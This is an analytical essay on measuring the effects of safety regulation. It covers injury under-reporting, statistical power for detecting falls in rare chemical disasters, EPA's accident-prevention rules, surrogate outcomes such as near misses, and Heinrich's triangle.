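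Later in the 1980s, OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to a congressional committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. These factories are unlikely to have suddenly become twice as dangerous. A difference-in-differences study that used their injury logs would have attributed the increase to any safety law that took effect at the same time.

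### Do certified safety systems prevent injuries or hide them?

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like a planning mandate, it required a management system rather than particular results, but adoption was voluntary. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed. They estimate that certification reduced recorded injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

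Under-reporting could produce the same result, because the injury figures came from the BLS survey, which relies on employers' own logs.

The pattern across types of injury makes this less likely. LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast from a certification company, gives further results from an earlier draft of the research. Cases with time away from work fell by 19%, almost as much as all cases. If certification mainly discouraged reporting, we would expect these cases to fall less, because a worker's absence is harder to hide than a minor injury. Restricted-duty cases fell too, so employers were not simply putting injured people on light duties instead of sending them home. The estimate for the most severe injuries was too imprecise to settle the question.

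On balance, this evidence favours a real improvement. If certification also led firms to keep better records, the true reduction was larger than 20%.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that workplaces with fewer recorded injuries were more likely to seek certification. In the draft, each additional recorded case was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard within two years. They interpret this as safer workplaces joining, but the same pattern would appear if workplaces that record fewer of their injuries were more likely to join. Comparing changes in recorded injuries removes a difference in recording only if that difference stays constant over time.

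Recorded injuries at a sugar company in Guatemala fell markedly over four harvests after the company began investing more in safety in 2015. *Wet Bulb Globe Temperature and Recorded Occupational Injury Rates among Sugarcane Harvesters* suggests that the safety programme is one possible explanation, but also that injuries may have been severely under-reported. The estimated rate was 1.84 injuries per 100 workers a year, about a third of the rate the paper gives for American crop harvesters. The harvesters were paid by how much cane they cut, so stopping to report an injury could cost them money. Comparing a recorded rate with an outside benchmark like the American one can show that it is suspiciously low, but not whether reporting changed when the programme began.

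### Telling safety from silence

Comparing severe injuries with minor ones works best when firms almost always record the severe ones. Suppose the first programme in the table reduces every kind of injury by 20%, and the firm records every amputation. Recorded amputations fall by 20%, while recorded minor injuries rise by 12%. Dividing 1.12 by 0.80 gives 1.4, the factor by which the reporting rate for minor injuries rose (70/50).

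This calculation assumes that the programme reduces severe and minor injuries by the same proportion, but better gloves, for example, may prevent thousands of cuts and no explosions. Severe injuries are also rare enough that their yearly count varies considerably by chance. If a firm averages 20 a year and the underlying risk stays the same, the count will still fall by four or more from one year to the next more than a quarter of the time.

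Comparing injury trends by severity can reveal possible changes in reporting. Welch, Dong and colleagues (2007), in *Is the Apparent Decrease in Injury and Illness Rates in Construction*, found that the recorded rate of injuries with time off work in American construction fell by 51% between 1992 and 2003, while the death rate fell by only 16%. The industry had about 381 such recorded injuries for every death in 1992 and about 222 in 2003. If true injuries had fallen only as fast as deaths, the reporting rate would have dropped by 42%.

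But deaths are not a perfect guide to other injuries. Builders may have become better at preventing sprains than at preventing falls from roofs. Cases with restricted work rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 workers during the 1990s, so builders may also have moved more injured workers onto light duties. Some employers wrongly classified their staff as independent contractors, whose injuries do not go into the company's log. Welch and colleagues estimated that at least 14% of Massachusetts construction employers did this.

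Measuring injury costs is another way to give severe injuries more weight. *Quality Management and Job Quality* compares California companies that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not. Fewer reports of minor injuries could explain this, although a few expensive cases can also hide a real improvement. By contrast, Levine, Toffel and Johnson found in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012) that California's random safety inspections reduced injury costs by more than they reduced the number of injuries. Fewer reports of minor injuries would not easily explain the larger fall in costs.

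Researchers can also use records that the firm does not control. Levine and colleagues took their injury figures from the workers' compensation system because inspectors often make firms complete their injury logs. They argued that inspections do not change the incentives to keep compensation records. This may not be true of a planning mandate. If the mandate requires safety training, and training encourages workers to claim, as it apparently did among the janitors, the mandate will affect compensation records too.

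Many injuries never reach the compensation system, and a mandate could change the share that do. IWH's *Workers exposed to common hazards more likely to report their injuries* describes a survey of 326 injured Canadian workers in which those who regularly faced common hazards were more likely to report their injuries. A programme that removes hazards could therefore reduce both the number of injuries and the share that workers report. Compensation claims would then fall by a larger percentage than injuries, making the programme look more effective than it was.

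Hospital records avoid some of these problems, because a badly hurt worker may seek treatment without making a claim. At one large construction site, Welch and colleagues estimated that the injury log included only 27% of the emergency-room cases that belonged in it. Across all industries, the number of work injuries treated in emergency rooms did not change between 1998 and 2003, while the official injury count fell. But hospital staff can record an injury as work-related only if they know it happened at work. About 15% of the apprentice carpenters knew of co-workers who had used private health insurance for a work injury, most often because employers look unfavourably on people who claim compensation. Such patients have a reason to hide where they were hurt, and if a mandate makes them more willing to tell the truth, the number of work injuries in hospital records will rise too.

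Auditors can measure the reporting rate directly by checking randomly chosen logs against medical records. The choice has to be random because a check of suspicious logs cannot show how complete the others are. Suppose the auditors identify 200 genuine injuries from before the programme and 200 from after it, and find 100 of the earlier injuries and 140 of the later ones in the firms' logs. The reporting rate rose from 50% to 70%, so the 12% increase in recorded injuries implies a fall of about 20% in actual injuries. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the true fall runs from about 6% to 32%, and allowing for chance in the injury counts would widen it.

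The audit assumes that injuries missing from the medical records are at least as likely to be in the log as injuries in those records. It can also change how firms record injuries, as OSHA's fines did. Auditing old logs from before and after the mandate, without warning, reduces this risk. Auditors should also check unregulated firms, in case reporting changed everywhere.

The results of ordinary inspections are a weaker substitute. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and below the injury rate at which OSHA targeted them for inspection. An inspection lowered the reported rate of cases with time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by about 20%. They doubt that under-reporting explains this, partly because OSHA later cited only 0.32% of workplaces above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it for record-keeping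 violations. These low rates are reassuring only if inspectors returned to enough workplaces and checked their logs carefully. Li and Singleton also found no sign that firms had lowered their reported rates to stay below the cutoff, but they tested this on reports made before the inspection, whereas the inspection's effect is measured from later reports.

An evaluator with no outside records can still track the ratio of near misses to injuries. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a dropped hammer landing beside someone. Near misses are easy to ignore, so reports of them should respond strongly to a change in openness. If near-miss reports rise from 100 to 300 while recorded injuries stay at 50, people are probably reporting more. If near-miss reports fall to 20, the evaluator should suspect underreporting. In Edmondson's hospitals, staff in the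 better-led units also recorded more errors that someone had caught before they reached the patient.

The ratio of reported near misses to reported injuries is a reliable sign of workers' willingness to report only if the true ratio stays constant. A safety net under a roof turns deadly falls into near misses, which raises the reported ratio even if workers are no more willing to report. Managers can also raise it by requiring every worker to hand in two near-miss cards a month. Workers will then find two near misses to report, whether or not they feel safer reporting injuries.

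## How much data would it take to detect a fall in rare disasters?

For a disaster that happens about once a year, a researcher would need roughly 46 years of records before a law and 46 years after it to have a good chance of detecting that the law had halved the risk. For a disaster that happens once a decade, the researcher would need roughly 460 years on each side. Both figures assume perfect records and an industry that does not otherwise change, so biased comparisons and incomplete reporting make a fall in risk harder to detect.

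### How many events a study needs

The usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the expected count over *T* years is μ = λ*T*, and the chance of exactly *k* events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The standard deviation of the count is √μ. A count that averages 100 therefore typically differs from its average by about 10, or 10%, while one that averages 4 differs by about 2, or 50%.

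To compare two periods, it helps to take square roots, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about ½ unless the average is very small. The difference between two such roots has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. A 5% test, which wrongly reports a change one time in 20 when nothing has changed, requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% statistical power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard deviations larger again:

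$$\sqrt{\mu_{\text{before}}} - \sqrt{\mu_{\text{after}}} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.71 \approx 1.98$$

If the law cuts the rate by a share *s* and the two periods are equally long, then μ after the law is (1 − *s*) times μ before it, and

$$\mu_{\text{before}} = \left(\frac{1.98}{1-\sqrt{1-s}}\right)^2$$

For a halving, *s* = 0.5, and the study needs about 46 events before the law and 23 after it. The formula is approximate, and exact tests need slightly more events. The table gives results for other effects and base rates.

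| True reduction | Events before | Events after | Years on each side at 10 a year | At 1 a year | At 1 a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 | 149 | 1,490 | 14,900 |
| 20% | 352 | 282 | 35 | 352 | 3,520 |
| 30% | 147 | 103 | 15 | 147 | 1,470 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 | 5 | 46 | 460 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 160 |

A law that prevented a fifth of all disasters would be well worth having, but detecting that reduction takes nearly eight times as many events as detecting a fall of half.

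If the researcher knew the earlier rate exactly, 23 years of data after the law would be enough to detect a halving from one disaster a year. Adding an unregulated comparison group removes bias but makes the estimate less precise, because that group's counts also vary by chance. If the comparison group also averages one disaster a year and its rate doesn't change, difference-in-differences has only about a 55% chance of detecting the halving with 46 years on each side of the law. It would need about 80 years on each side to get back to 80%.

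Real accidents also cluster, for instance when a hurricane floods several plants in the same week. If the variance of the count is twice its average, the study needs twice as many events.

### What a decade without a disaster rules out

When no disaster happens at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. The chance of no events in *n* years is *e*^(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5% gives

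$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, ten years without a disaster rule out only rates above 0.3 a year, or about one disaster every three years. If the rate before the law was one disaster a decade, the country would need 60 years without a disaster to show that the law had at least halved it.

Observing many plants instead of many years doesn't solve this problem. If 1,000 plants each run for ten years without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is 3 per 10,000 plant-years, which still allows 0.3 disasters a year across all 1,000 plants.

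### What American accident records can detect

EPA's 1996 rule on chemical accidents created the Risk Management Program, which had 11,510 registered facilities in 2023. These facilities must report accidents that cause deaths, injuries or significant damage. A 2024 revision also requires refineries and chemical plants to study whether they could switch to safer chemicals or designs. Some must also assess whether the safer options are practicable and put at least one safeguard in place. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes undoing much of the revision, counts 662 of these plants.

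The proposal's accident counts make it possible to work out how long a simple before-and-after study would have to run:

| Outcome | Accidents a year | Years on each side to detect a 50% cut | To detect a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with off-site harm, all facilities | 34 | 1.4 | 10 |
| All reportable accidents at the 662 plants | 37 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Accidents with off-site harm at the 662 plants | 9 | 5 | 39 |
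| Accidents in the relevant industries in New Jersey | about 1 | 46 | 352 |

National counts of ordinary accidents are therefore large enough to detect a big effect within a few years. The harder problem is identifying what caused a fall. According to EPA, accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a fall far too large to be chance. (The proposal gives these numbers for all facilities in one place and for only those in its strictest category in another.) If the decline was steady, a useless law that took effect halfway through would appear to have cut accidents by about 28%.

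Some of the 662 plants are also on the list because they recently had an accident. Regression to the mean would lower their accident count in later years even without the rule.

The trend also depends on which accidents are counted. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% "in recent years". Both trends could be real, but counting only accidents that hurt people leaves fewer events, so the result depends more on luck and on the choice of years.

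Deaths outside the plant are the harm that most distinguishes EPA's rule from OSHA's, and the records contain almost no information about them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), the final rule the agency now wants to undo, uses accidents from 2016 to 2020 as its baseline. Its figures imply 18 deaths on site in those five years and none off site, so no safety rule could have lowered the off-site count. By the rule of three, zero off-site deaths in five years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 fatal off-site accidents a year.

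### Why "no significant effect" is not evidence of no effect

New Jersey requires some plants to review safer technologies, and EPA has interpreted the state's record in two ways. In 2019 it found that accident rates in places with such programmes were no lower than the national rate. It concluded that a national requirement would probably not reduce accidents, and repealed the one it had adopted in 2017. In 2022 it decided that the relevant industries in New Jersey had too few accidents, zero to two a year, to support any conclusion.

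A power calculation supports the 2022 reading. Suppose New Jersey would average one accident a year without its requirement, and the national rate provides a perfect benchmark. If the requirement halved the accident rate, a test at the 5% level using ten years of data would detect the fall only about 27% of the time. The rest of the time, the requirement would be reported as having "no significant effect".

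If New Jersey had exactly the ten accidents in ten years that the national rate implied, the best estimate would be that the requirement had no effect, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a 52% fall to an 84% rise. To conclude that an effect is small, a researcher needs an interval that contains only small effects. Narrowing the interval to about 20% in either direction would take roughly 100 accidents, or a century of the state's records.

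In its 2026 proposal, EPA makes a similar mistake about individual plants. About 72% of the 662 plants had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, and EPA treats this as a sign that most of them don't need the extra requirements. These plants had 184 accidents in five years, or 0.28 per plant. If every plant had the same risk, about 76% would have had no accident, by luck alone. We should therefore expect most plants, including badly run ones, to have a clean five-year record. Plants differ in risk, and EPA calls a past accident one of the best predictors of future ones, but the 72% figure doesn't show which plants are safe.

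### Extreme losses, old records and few states

The number of accidents is easier to study than the damage they do, because a few accidents cause most of the damage. Monetised damage from accidents in the Risk Management Program ranged from $100 million to $700 million a year between 2016 and 2020. Among 43 refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, a highly toxic chemical, six accounted for 89% of accident costs over ten years. That is an average of roughly $200 million for each of the six and $4 million for each of the others.

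When the cost of an accident *X* varies, a study of total losses needs more events than a study of counts, by a factor of

$$\frac{E[X^2]}{(E[X])^2}$$

If 99 accidents in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $100 million, this factor is about 25. A study would then need about 1,170 accidents before the law, instead of 46, to detect that the law had halved total losses.

Some losses have even heavier tails. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the formula fails. With α = 1.25, halving the error in the average loss takes about 32 times as much data, compared with four times for losses with finite variance. If α is 1 or less, the average doesn't converge, however much data is collected. The records may also lack the most expensive accident. A Philadelphia refinery had a fire and explosions in 2019 but removed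 the damaged unit from the programme before its next report was due, so the accident is missing from EPA's baseline.

A longer study period doesn't always help, because the industry changes over time. A study that needed 46 years of data on each side of the 1996 rule would start in 1950 and end in 2042. Plants have changed their products, equipment and controls many times since 1950, so a change in the accident rate over such a period could have dozens of causes.

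Adding more plants may not help much either if only a few states have the law, because the results of plants in the same state tend to move together. If there are *m* plants in each state, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two plants in the same state, then *N* plants provide as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 14 states with 500 plants each and a correlation of just 0.02. The 7,000 plants are worth about 640 independent ones, and doubling the number of plants in every state raises this only to about 670.

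The limit is even stricter when only one state adopts a law. Suppose one of ten states passes a law and then has the largest fall in accidents. Even if the law did nothing, that state would have a one in ten chance of ranking first, so the result can't pass a 5% test based on ranking, however large the fall. Among all 50 states, New Jersey would have to rank first or second to pass, which is hard when a small state can go from one accident to none, a fall of 100%, by chance.

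Weak studies that do find a significant effect usually exaggerate it. Suppose a law prevents 20% of accidents, and researchers count 20 accidents before it. To pass the test used above, they must count nine or fewer afterwards, a fall of at least 55%. This will happen only about 4% of the time, but when it does, the estimate will be at least 2.75 times the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, these are the estimates readers will see.

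### Can a disaster that hasn't happened justify a rule?

In 2024 EPA estimated that its revised rule would cost about $257 million a year and that the accidents in its baseline caused $540 million a year in damage. The baseline includes no accident like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 3,700 people, or even the 1989 explosion in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 workers and caused $1.8 billion in property damage. EPA argued that it should also give weight to "less quantifiable potential catastrophic events", and that preventing even one would bring dramatic benefits.

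This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on a probability that EPA didn't state. Pasadena cost about $2 billion in total by the agency's valuation, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such explosion every eight years. Valuing the deaths at Bhopal at EPA's usual $10.4 million each gives about $38 billion, so preventing one Bhopal every 150 years would also be enough. American accident records can't show whether the annual risk of a Bhopal is one in 150, one in 1,000 or much smaller.

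In its 2026 proposal, EPA left such disasters out of the calculation and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of the required safeguards, about $169 million a year, with average accident damage of $278 million a year at the plants that would have to install them. The safeguards would have to prevent at least 60% of that damage to break even, or 75% counting the cost of the required studies. EPA said it knew of no data suggesting they would prevent even half.

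The break-even figure is very sensitive to luck. If these plants had had one more accident on the scale of Pasadena during the ten years, average damage would have been about $480 million a year, and the safeguards would have had to prevent only 35% of it to break even.

EPA also justified the proposal by citing a lack of "specific data" showing that the requirements reduce accidents. For most of the new requirements, such data could not exist yet, because plants don't have to comply until 10 May 2027. The agency had no such data in 2024 either, when it relied on case studies, the views of accident investigators and other researchers, and its own technical judgement. When the records can't show whether a requirement reduces accidents, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

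States and local governments objected in May 2026, in comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), that EPA had not shown a sufficient basis for changing the rule. The comment period had closed by August, and the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule later that year. The proposal would keep the safer-technology study for newly built processes and collect information on which safer designs firms adopt and why they reject others. Later researchers could use this information, but it would mostly cover what firms do rather than how many disasters they avoid.

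### Partial remedies

The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of the 2018 report, repeats that effects on catastrophic risk "can be difficult to discern" and adds that systematic research is lacking on which types of regulation work and under what conditions. Besides studying near misses and other precursors, researchers can pool data, combine them with prior knowledge or model the risk directly.

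Pooling countries or industries gives a study more disasters to count, but the law may not work equally well everywhere. Suppose ten similar countries adopt a planning mandate, and it halves disasters in five of them and does nothing in the rest. The average reduction is 25%, and detecting that takes about 219 disasters before the law, compared with 46 for a 50% reduction. The pooled study has ten times the data but needs nearly five times as much, so it finishes only about twice as fast. The average may also describe none of the ten countries. Differences in what each country calls a disaster, or in what its mandate requires, add uncertainty. The National Academies committee drew on case studies from four countries and two industries, which can show how mandates operate in practice but include far too few disasters for a statistical comparison.

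Bayesian updating lets a researcher learn something from a short record instead of waiting for a significant result. The researcher states a prior probability that the law works, and then multiplies the odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts the record than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{doesn't}\mid\text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{doesn't})} \times \frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{doesn't})}$$

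Suppose an industry averages one disaster a decade, and a new law either halves that risk or does nothing. The chance of a decade without a disaster is 61% if the law works and 37% if it doesn't, so such a decade is 1.65 times as likely if the law works. After seeing one, someone who started out 50% confident that the law works should move to 62%. Someone who started at 20% should move only to 29%, so the two would still disagree about as much as before. If one disaster happens in that decade, the person who started at 50% should drop only to 45%. It would take about 59 years without a disaster to move that person from 50% to 95%.

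Such a calculation shows how little evidence a decade without a disaster provides, and it can help a government that has to decide now. But with so few events, the result depends mostly on the prior, so the researcher should explain where the prior came from and show how the result changes with other priors.

Engineering models can supply a prior, or an estimate where no disaster has happened. Aiken and Brumbaugh's *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* describes how American regulators estimate the benefits of car safety technology. They count deaths and injuries in the relevant crashes, multiply by the share the technology would prevent, and put a monetary value on the result. The share often comes from crash tests, computer simulations or expert judgement. This works well for cars because crashes are common and engineers can test the technology. Aiken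 and Brumbaugh point out that the method is limited when a new risk has not yet caused any deaths, because it starts from past deaths, and that some goals, such as a better "safety culture", may have no measurable outcome.

For a chemical plant, engineers can instead break a disaster down into smaller failures whose rates they know better. Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a decade, and the alarm that warns operators fails one time in 100. Engineers would predict a disaster every 1,000 years. If the plant's safety plan adds a second alarm that is just as reliable, and the alarms fail independently, the prediction becomes one every 100,000 years. But if both alarms use a power supply that is down one time in 1,000, the plant should expect a disaster about every 9,000 years, so the second alarm makes it about nine times safer rather than 100 times.

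No accident record is long enough to show which of these predictions is right. The answer therefore depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which engineers have to check by inspecting the wiring. The model can also miss a hazard that the plan introduces. EPA raises this danger in its 2026 proposal when it discusses replacing one chemical with another. The model estimates what a plan would achieve if the plant carried it out, so an evaluator of the mandate still has to find out how many plants carried out their plans.

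## Can near misses and other early signs stand in for disasters?

Near misses, leaks and overdue inspections can show fairly quickly whether a law has changed conditions at the plants it covers. They can show that the law has prevented disasters only if researchers know how these events relate to disasters and the law has not changed that relationship.

Frequent events are useful because evaluators don't have to wait long for them. An industry that averages one disaster a year might have 500 serious leaks. Evaluators would then need less than nine months of records from before the law to detect a 20% fall in leaks, compared with 352 years to detect the same fall in disasters. A frequent event measured in place of a rare harm is called a surrogate outcome. Many surrogates are leading indicators, measures such as overdue inspections that should signal a rise in risk before any harm occurs.

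When OSHA adopted its process safety management rule, it projected that the rule would cut risk by 80% and prevent 264 deaths a year by its sixth to tenth years. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*, found that the limited accident data did not support such expectations. They suspected that many firms had no effective safety system in operation, but the data would also fit the possibility that such systems don't prevent major accidents. To test these explanations, researchers need a way to tell good systems from bad ones before a major accident happens.

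### What makes a surrogate valid

A cancer trial may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, because it would take years to learn whether patients live longer. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which such a substitute is safe. For a planning mandate, it requires that once we know how many leaks a plant has had, learning whether the law covers it tells us nothing more about its chance of a disaster. If *Y* stands for disasters, *S* for the surrogate and *D* for whether the law covers the plant, then

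$$P(Y \mid S, D) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Using an early sign such as leaks as a surrogate for disasters assumes that the law affects disasters only through that surrogate. If the law also affects them in other ways, the surrogate can mislead in either direction. EPA's chemical accident rule requires an emergency response plan, which could save lives during a toxic release without preventing any leaks. Counting leaks would then understate the rule's benefit. If engineers fixed leaking seals but neglected the pressure-relief valves, counting leaks would overstate the benefit.

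Prentice's condition can fail even when a law affects the harm only through leaks, if something unmeasured affects both leaks and the harm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes this point about short-term outcomes in general.

Suppose a law covers 100 refrigerated warehouses and 100 refineries. One leak in 100,000 at the warehouses becomes a disaster, compared with one in 10,000 at the refineries. The new plans halve leaks at the warehouses, where nobody had looked for them before. At the refineries, engineers spend so much time on paperwork that maintenance slips and leaks rise by 10%.

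| | Leaks a year, before | Leaks a year, after | Disasters a century, before | Disasters a century, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refineries | 2,000 | 2,200 | 20 | 22 |
| All plants | 3,000 | 2,700 | 21 | 22.5 |

Leaks fall by 10%, but disasters rise by 7%. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which the law improves the surrogate and the surrogate predicts the harm, but the harm still gets worse. A spurious correlation doesn't explain the result, because leaks do cause disasters in this example. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) traces the paradox to the lack of data on the real outcome and to an unmeasured factor, which here is the type of plant. A researcher who counted leaks separately at warehouses and refineries would see the danger.

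*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to leaks, they are:

- Plants with more leaks have a higher risk of disaster, with or without the law.
- The law reduces leaks across the whole range, so that the share of plants above any given number of leaks does not rise.
- Among plants with the same number of leaks, disasters are no more common under the law.

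The example breaks the condition about the whole range. If all the refineries are alike, each goes from 20 leaks a year to 22, so the share with more than 21 leaks rises from zero to half. A researcher could see this from leak records alone, but would need data on disasters to check whether plants with equal numbers of leaks also have equal numbers of disasters.

### Learning the link from past disasters

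Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the outcome that matters. Their method uses two sets of data. One contains the surrogates and the final outcome, but need not record who was subject to the policy. The researcher uses it to estimate the expected outcome for each combination of surrogates, which is the surrogate index:

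$$\mu(s) = E[Y \mid S = s]$$

The other set contains the surrogates for people or plants with and without the policy, but not the final outcome. The policy's estimated effect is the difference in the average index:

$$\tau = E[\mu(S) \mid D=1] - E[\mu(S) \mid D=0]$$

Suppose past records show that each extra leak a year adds 1 in 10,000 to a plant's annual chance of a major fire, and each overdue inspection adds 1 in 50,000. If a law reduces leaks by 4 and overdue inspections by 10 at the average plant, it lowers the annual chance of a fire by 6 in 10,000. Across 1,000 plants, that prevents 0.6 fires a year.

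This calculation requires three assumptions. First, the plants with and without the law must be comparable, which again raises the problem of policy endogeneity. Second, Prentice's condition must hold for the surrogates taken together. Third, the relationship between surrogates and disasters must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that the two datasets can't test these assumptions, because no plant has both its legal status and its final outcome recorded.

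"The Surrogate Index" tests the method on a job training programme in California that already had nine years of results. The test left out the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used data from three other sites to estimate how people's work, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted their later employment. The predicted effect for Riverside was close to the real one. Its standard error was 35% smaller, because the index leaves out much of the luck that affects people's jobs in later years. In a disaster such as a gas explosion, the equivalent luck is whether the leaking gas meets a spark.

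Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-term effects correctly in several studies. An internet company can do this quickly. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) checked the method against 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests, each of them shorter, outweighed the loss of reliability.

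Nobody has data on 200 planning mandates with known effects on explosions. Researchers can still estimate the index, which predicts explosions from signs such as leaks and overdue inspections, because they can use disasters from other countries and earlier decades, whether or not those places had a mandate. But with records of only five explosions, they could not tell how much risk an extra leak adds, let alone separate the effect of leaks from that of overdue inspections. If they go back to 1970 to find more explosions, they have to assume that a leak was as dangerous then as it is now.

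### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have long relied on a much simpler link between near misses and major injuries. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Drawn as layers, the numbers form a triangle with near misses at the bottom and major injuries at the top. Many people took this to mean that reducing near misses would reduce major injuries in proportion.

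One objection is that nobody can check Heinrich's figures. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that later researchers have had no access to the original data, and that it is unclear whether the data came from a single workplace or a whole industry. A more basic objection is that a ratio between two totals does not show that the events share a cause. For example, better bicycle locks would not prevent murders even in a town with 300 bicycle thefts for every murder.

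Moore and colleagues used records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser events in one year predicted a fatal event there in the next. These events did predict fatal ones, but much of the link reflected mine size, since more hours of work mean more accidents of every kind. The table shows how much each additional event raised the probability of a fatal event the following year.

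| One more of these in a year | Ignoring hours worked | Allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 8% | 2% |
| Reportable injury without lost days | 19% | about 1%, not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% | about 1%, not significant |
| Permanently disabling injury | more than sixfold | 37% |

Moore and colleagues point out that adjusting for hours worked may overcorrect, because hours also influence the number of lesser events. Days lost to injuries predicted fatal events better than most of the event counts did. After adjustment for hours, mines that lost more than 100 days to injuries in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal event the next year as mines that lost none.

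Near misses and deaths had very different causes. Roof falls made up 73% of the reported near misses but caused only 9% of the deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of the deaths but accounted for 0.4% of the near misses. If a law halved roof falls of every severity and changed nothing else, near misses would fall by 37% and deaths by about 4%. An evaluator who used Heinrich's ratio would expect deaths to fall by 37% too. It would be better to break down both near misses and deaths by cause, and treat a fall in near misses as evidence of fewer deaths only where the causes are plausibly related.

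Even this study provides little evidence about disasters. To stop one catastrophe from dominating the results, Moore and colleagues counted each year in which a mine had any deaths as a single event, however many people died. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 miners, therefore counted the same as a year in which one miner died in a fall from a ladder.

### Texas City and the wrong kind of safety

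On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had been reducing personal injuries at its American refineries, and it took the lower injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that relying on injury rates had given BP "a false sense of confidence".

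Most recorded injuries are things like strains, cuts and falls. Gloves and handrails prevent many of them but don't make a vessel less likely to overfill with petrol. Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia had an excellent safety record before a fire in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for 19 days. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that firms attend to what they measure, so focusing on injuries that keep people off work can make them complacent about major hazards.

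*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether everyday safety predicts major accidents. It matched the injury records of 1,086 American chemical facilities to the accidents those facilities reported to the EPA between 1996 and 2000. Facilities that had an accident involving a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or major property damage averaged 2.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year. The others averaged 3.5, so at face value a higher injury rate seemed to indicate a lower risk of a major accident.

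The reason was the type of plant, as in the example of the warehouses and refineries. Poultry processors injure many workers but store relatively little that can explode, while petrochemical plants injure fewer workers but store much more that can explode. Elliott and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of dangerous chemicals at each facility and how far the quantities exceeded EPA's thresholds. After this adjustment, injury rates had no statistically significant link with major accidents in either direction. Facilities with very high injury rates appeared to have more chemical accidents that hurt people, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

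Only 53 of the facilities had an accident in the more serious group, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Still, it does not support the belief that a low injury rate means a low risk of disaster. Even if injury records were perfect, a planning mandate could have reduced injuries without changing the risk of an explosion.

### Four tiers of warning signs

After Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, asked for a national standard on process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published one in 2010, known as Recommended Practice 754. API (2012) told the CSB how its four tiers work:

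| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A leak that seriously harms people or property |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that still exceeds a set quantity |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure above the safe limit, or a pipe that fails inspection |
| 4 | How well the plant runs its safety system | Training, equipment checks and emergency drills completed on time |

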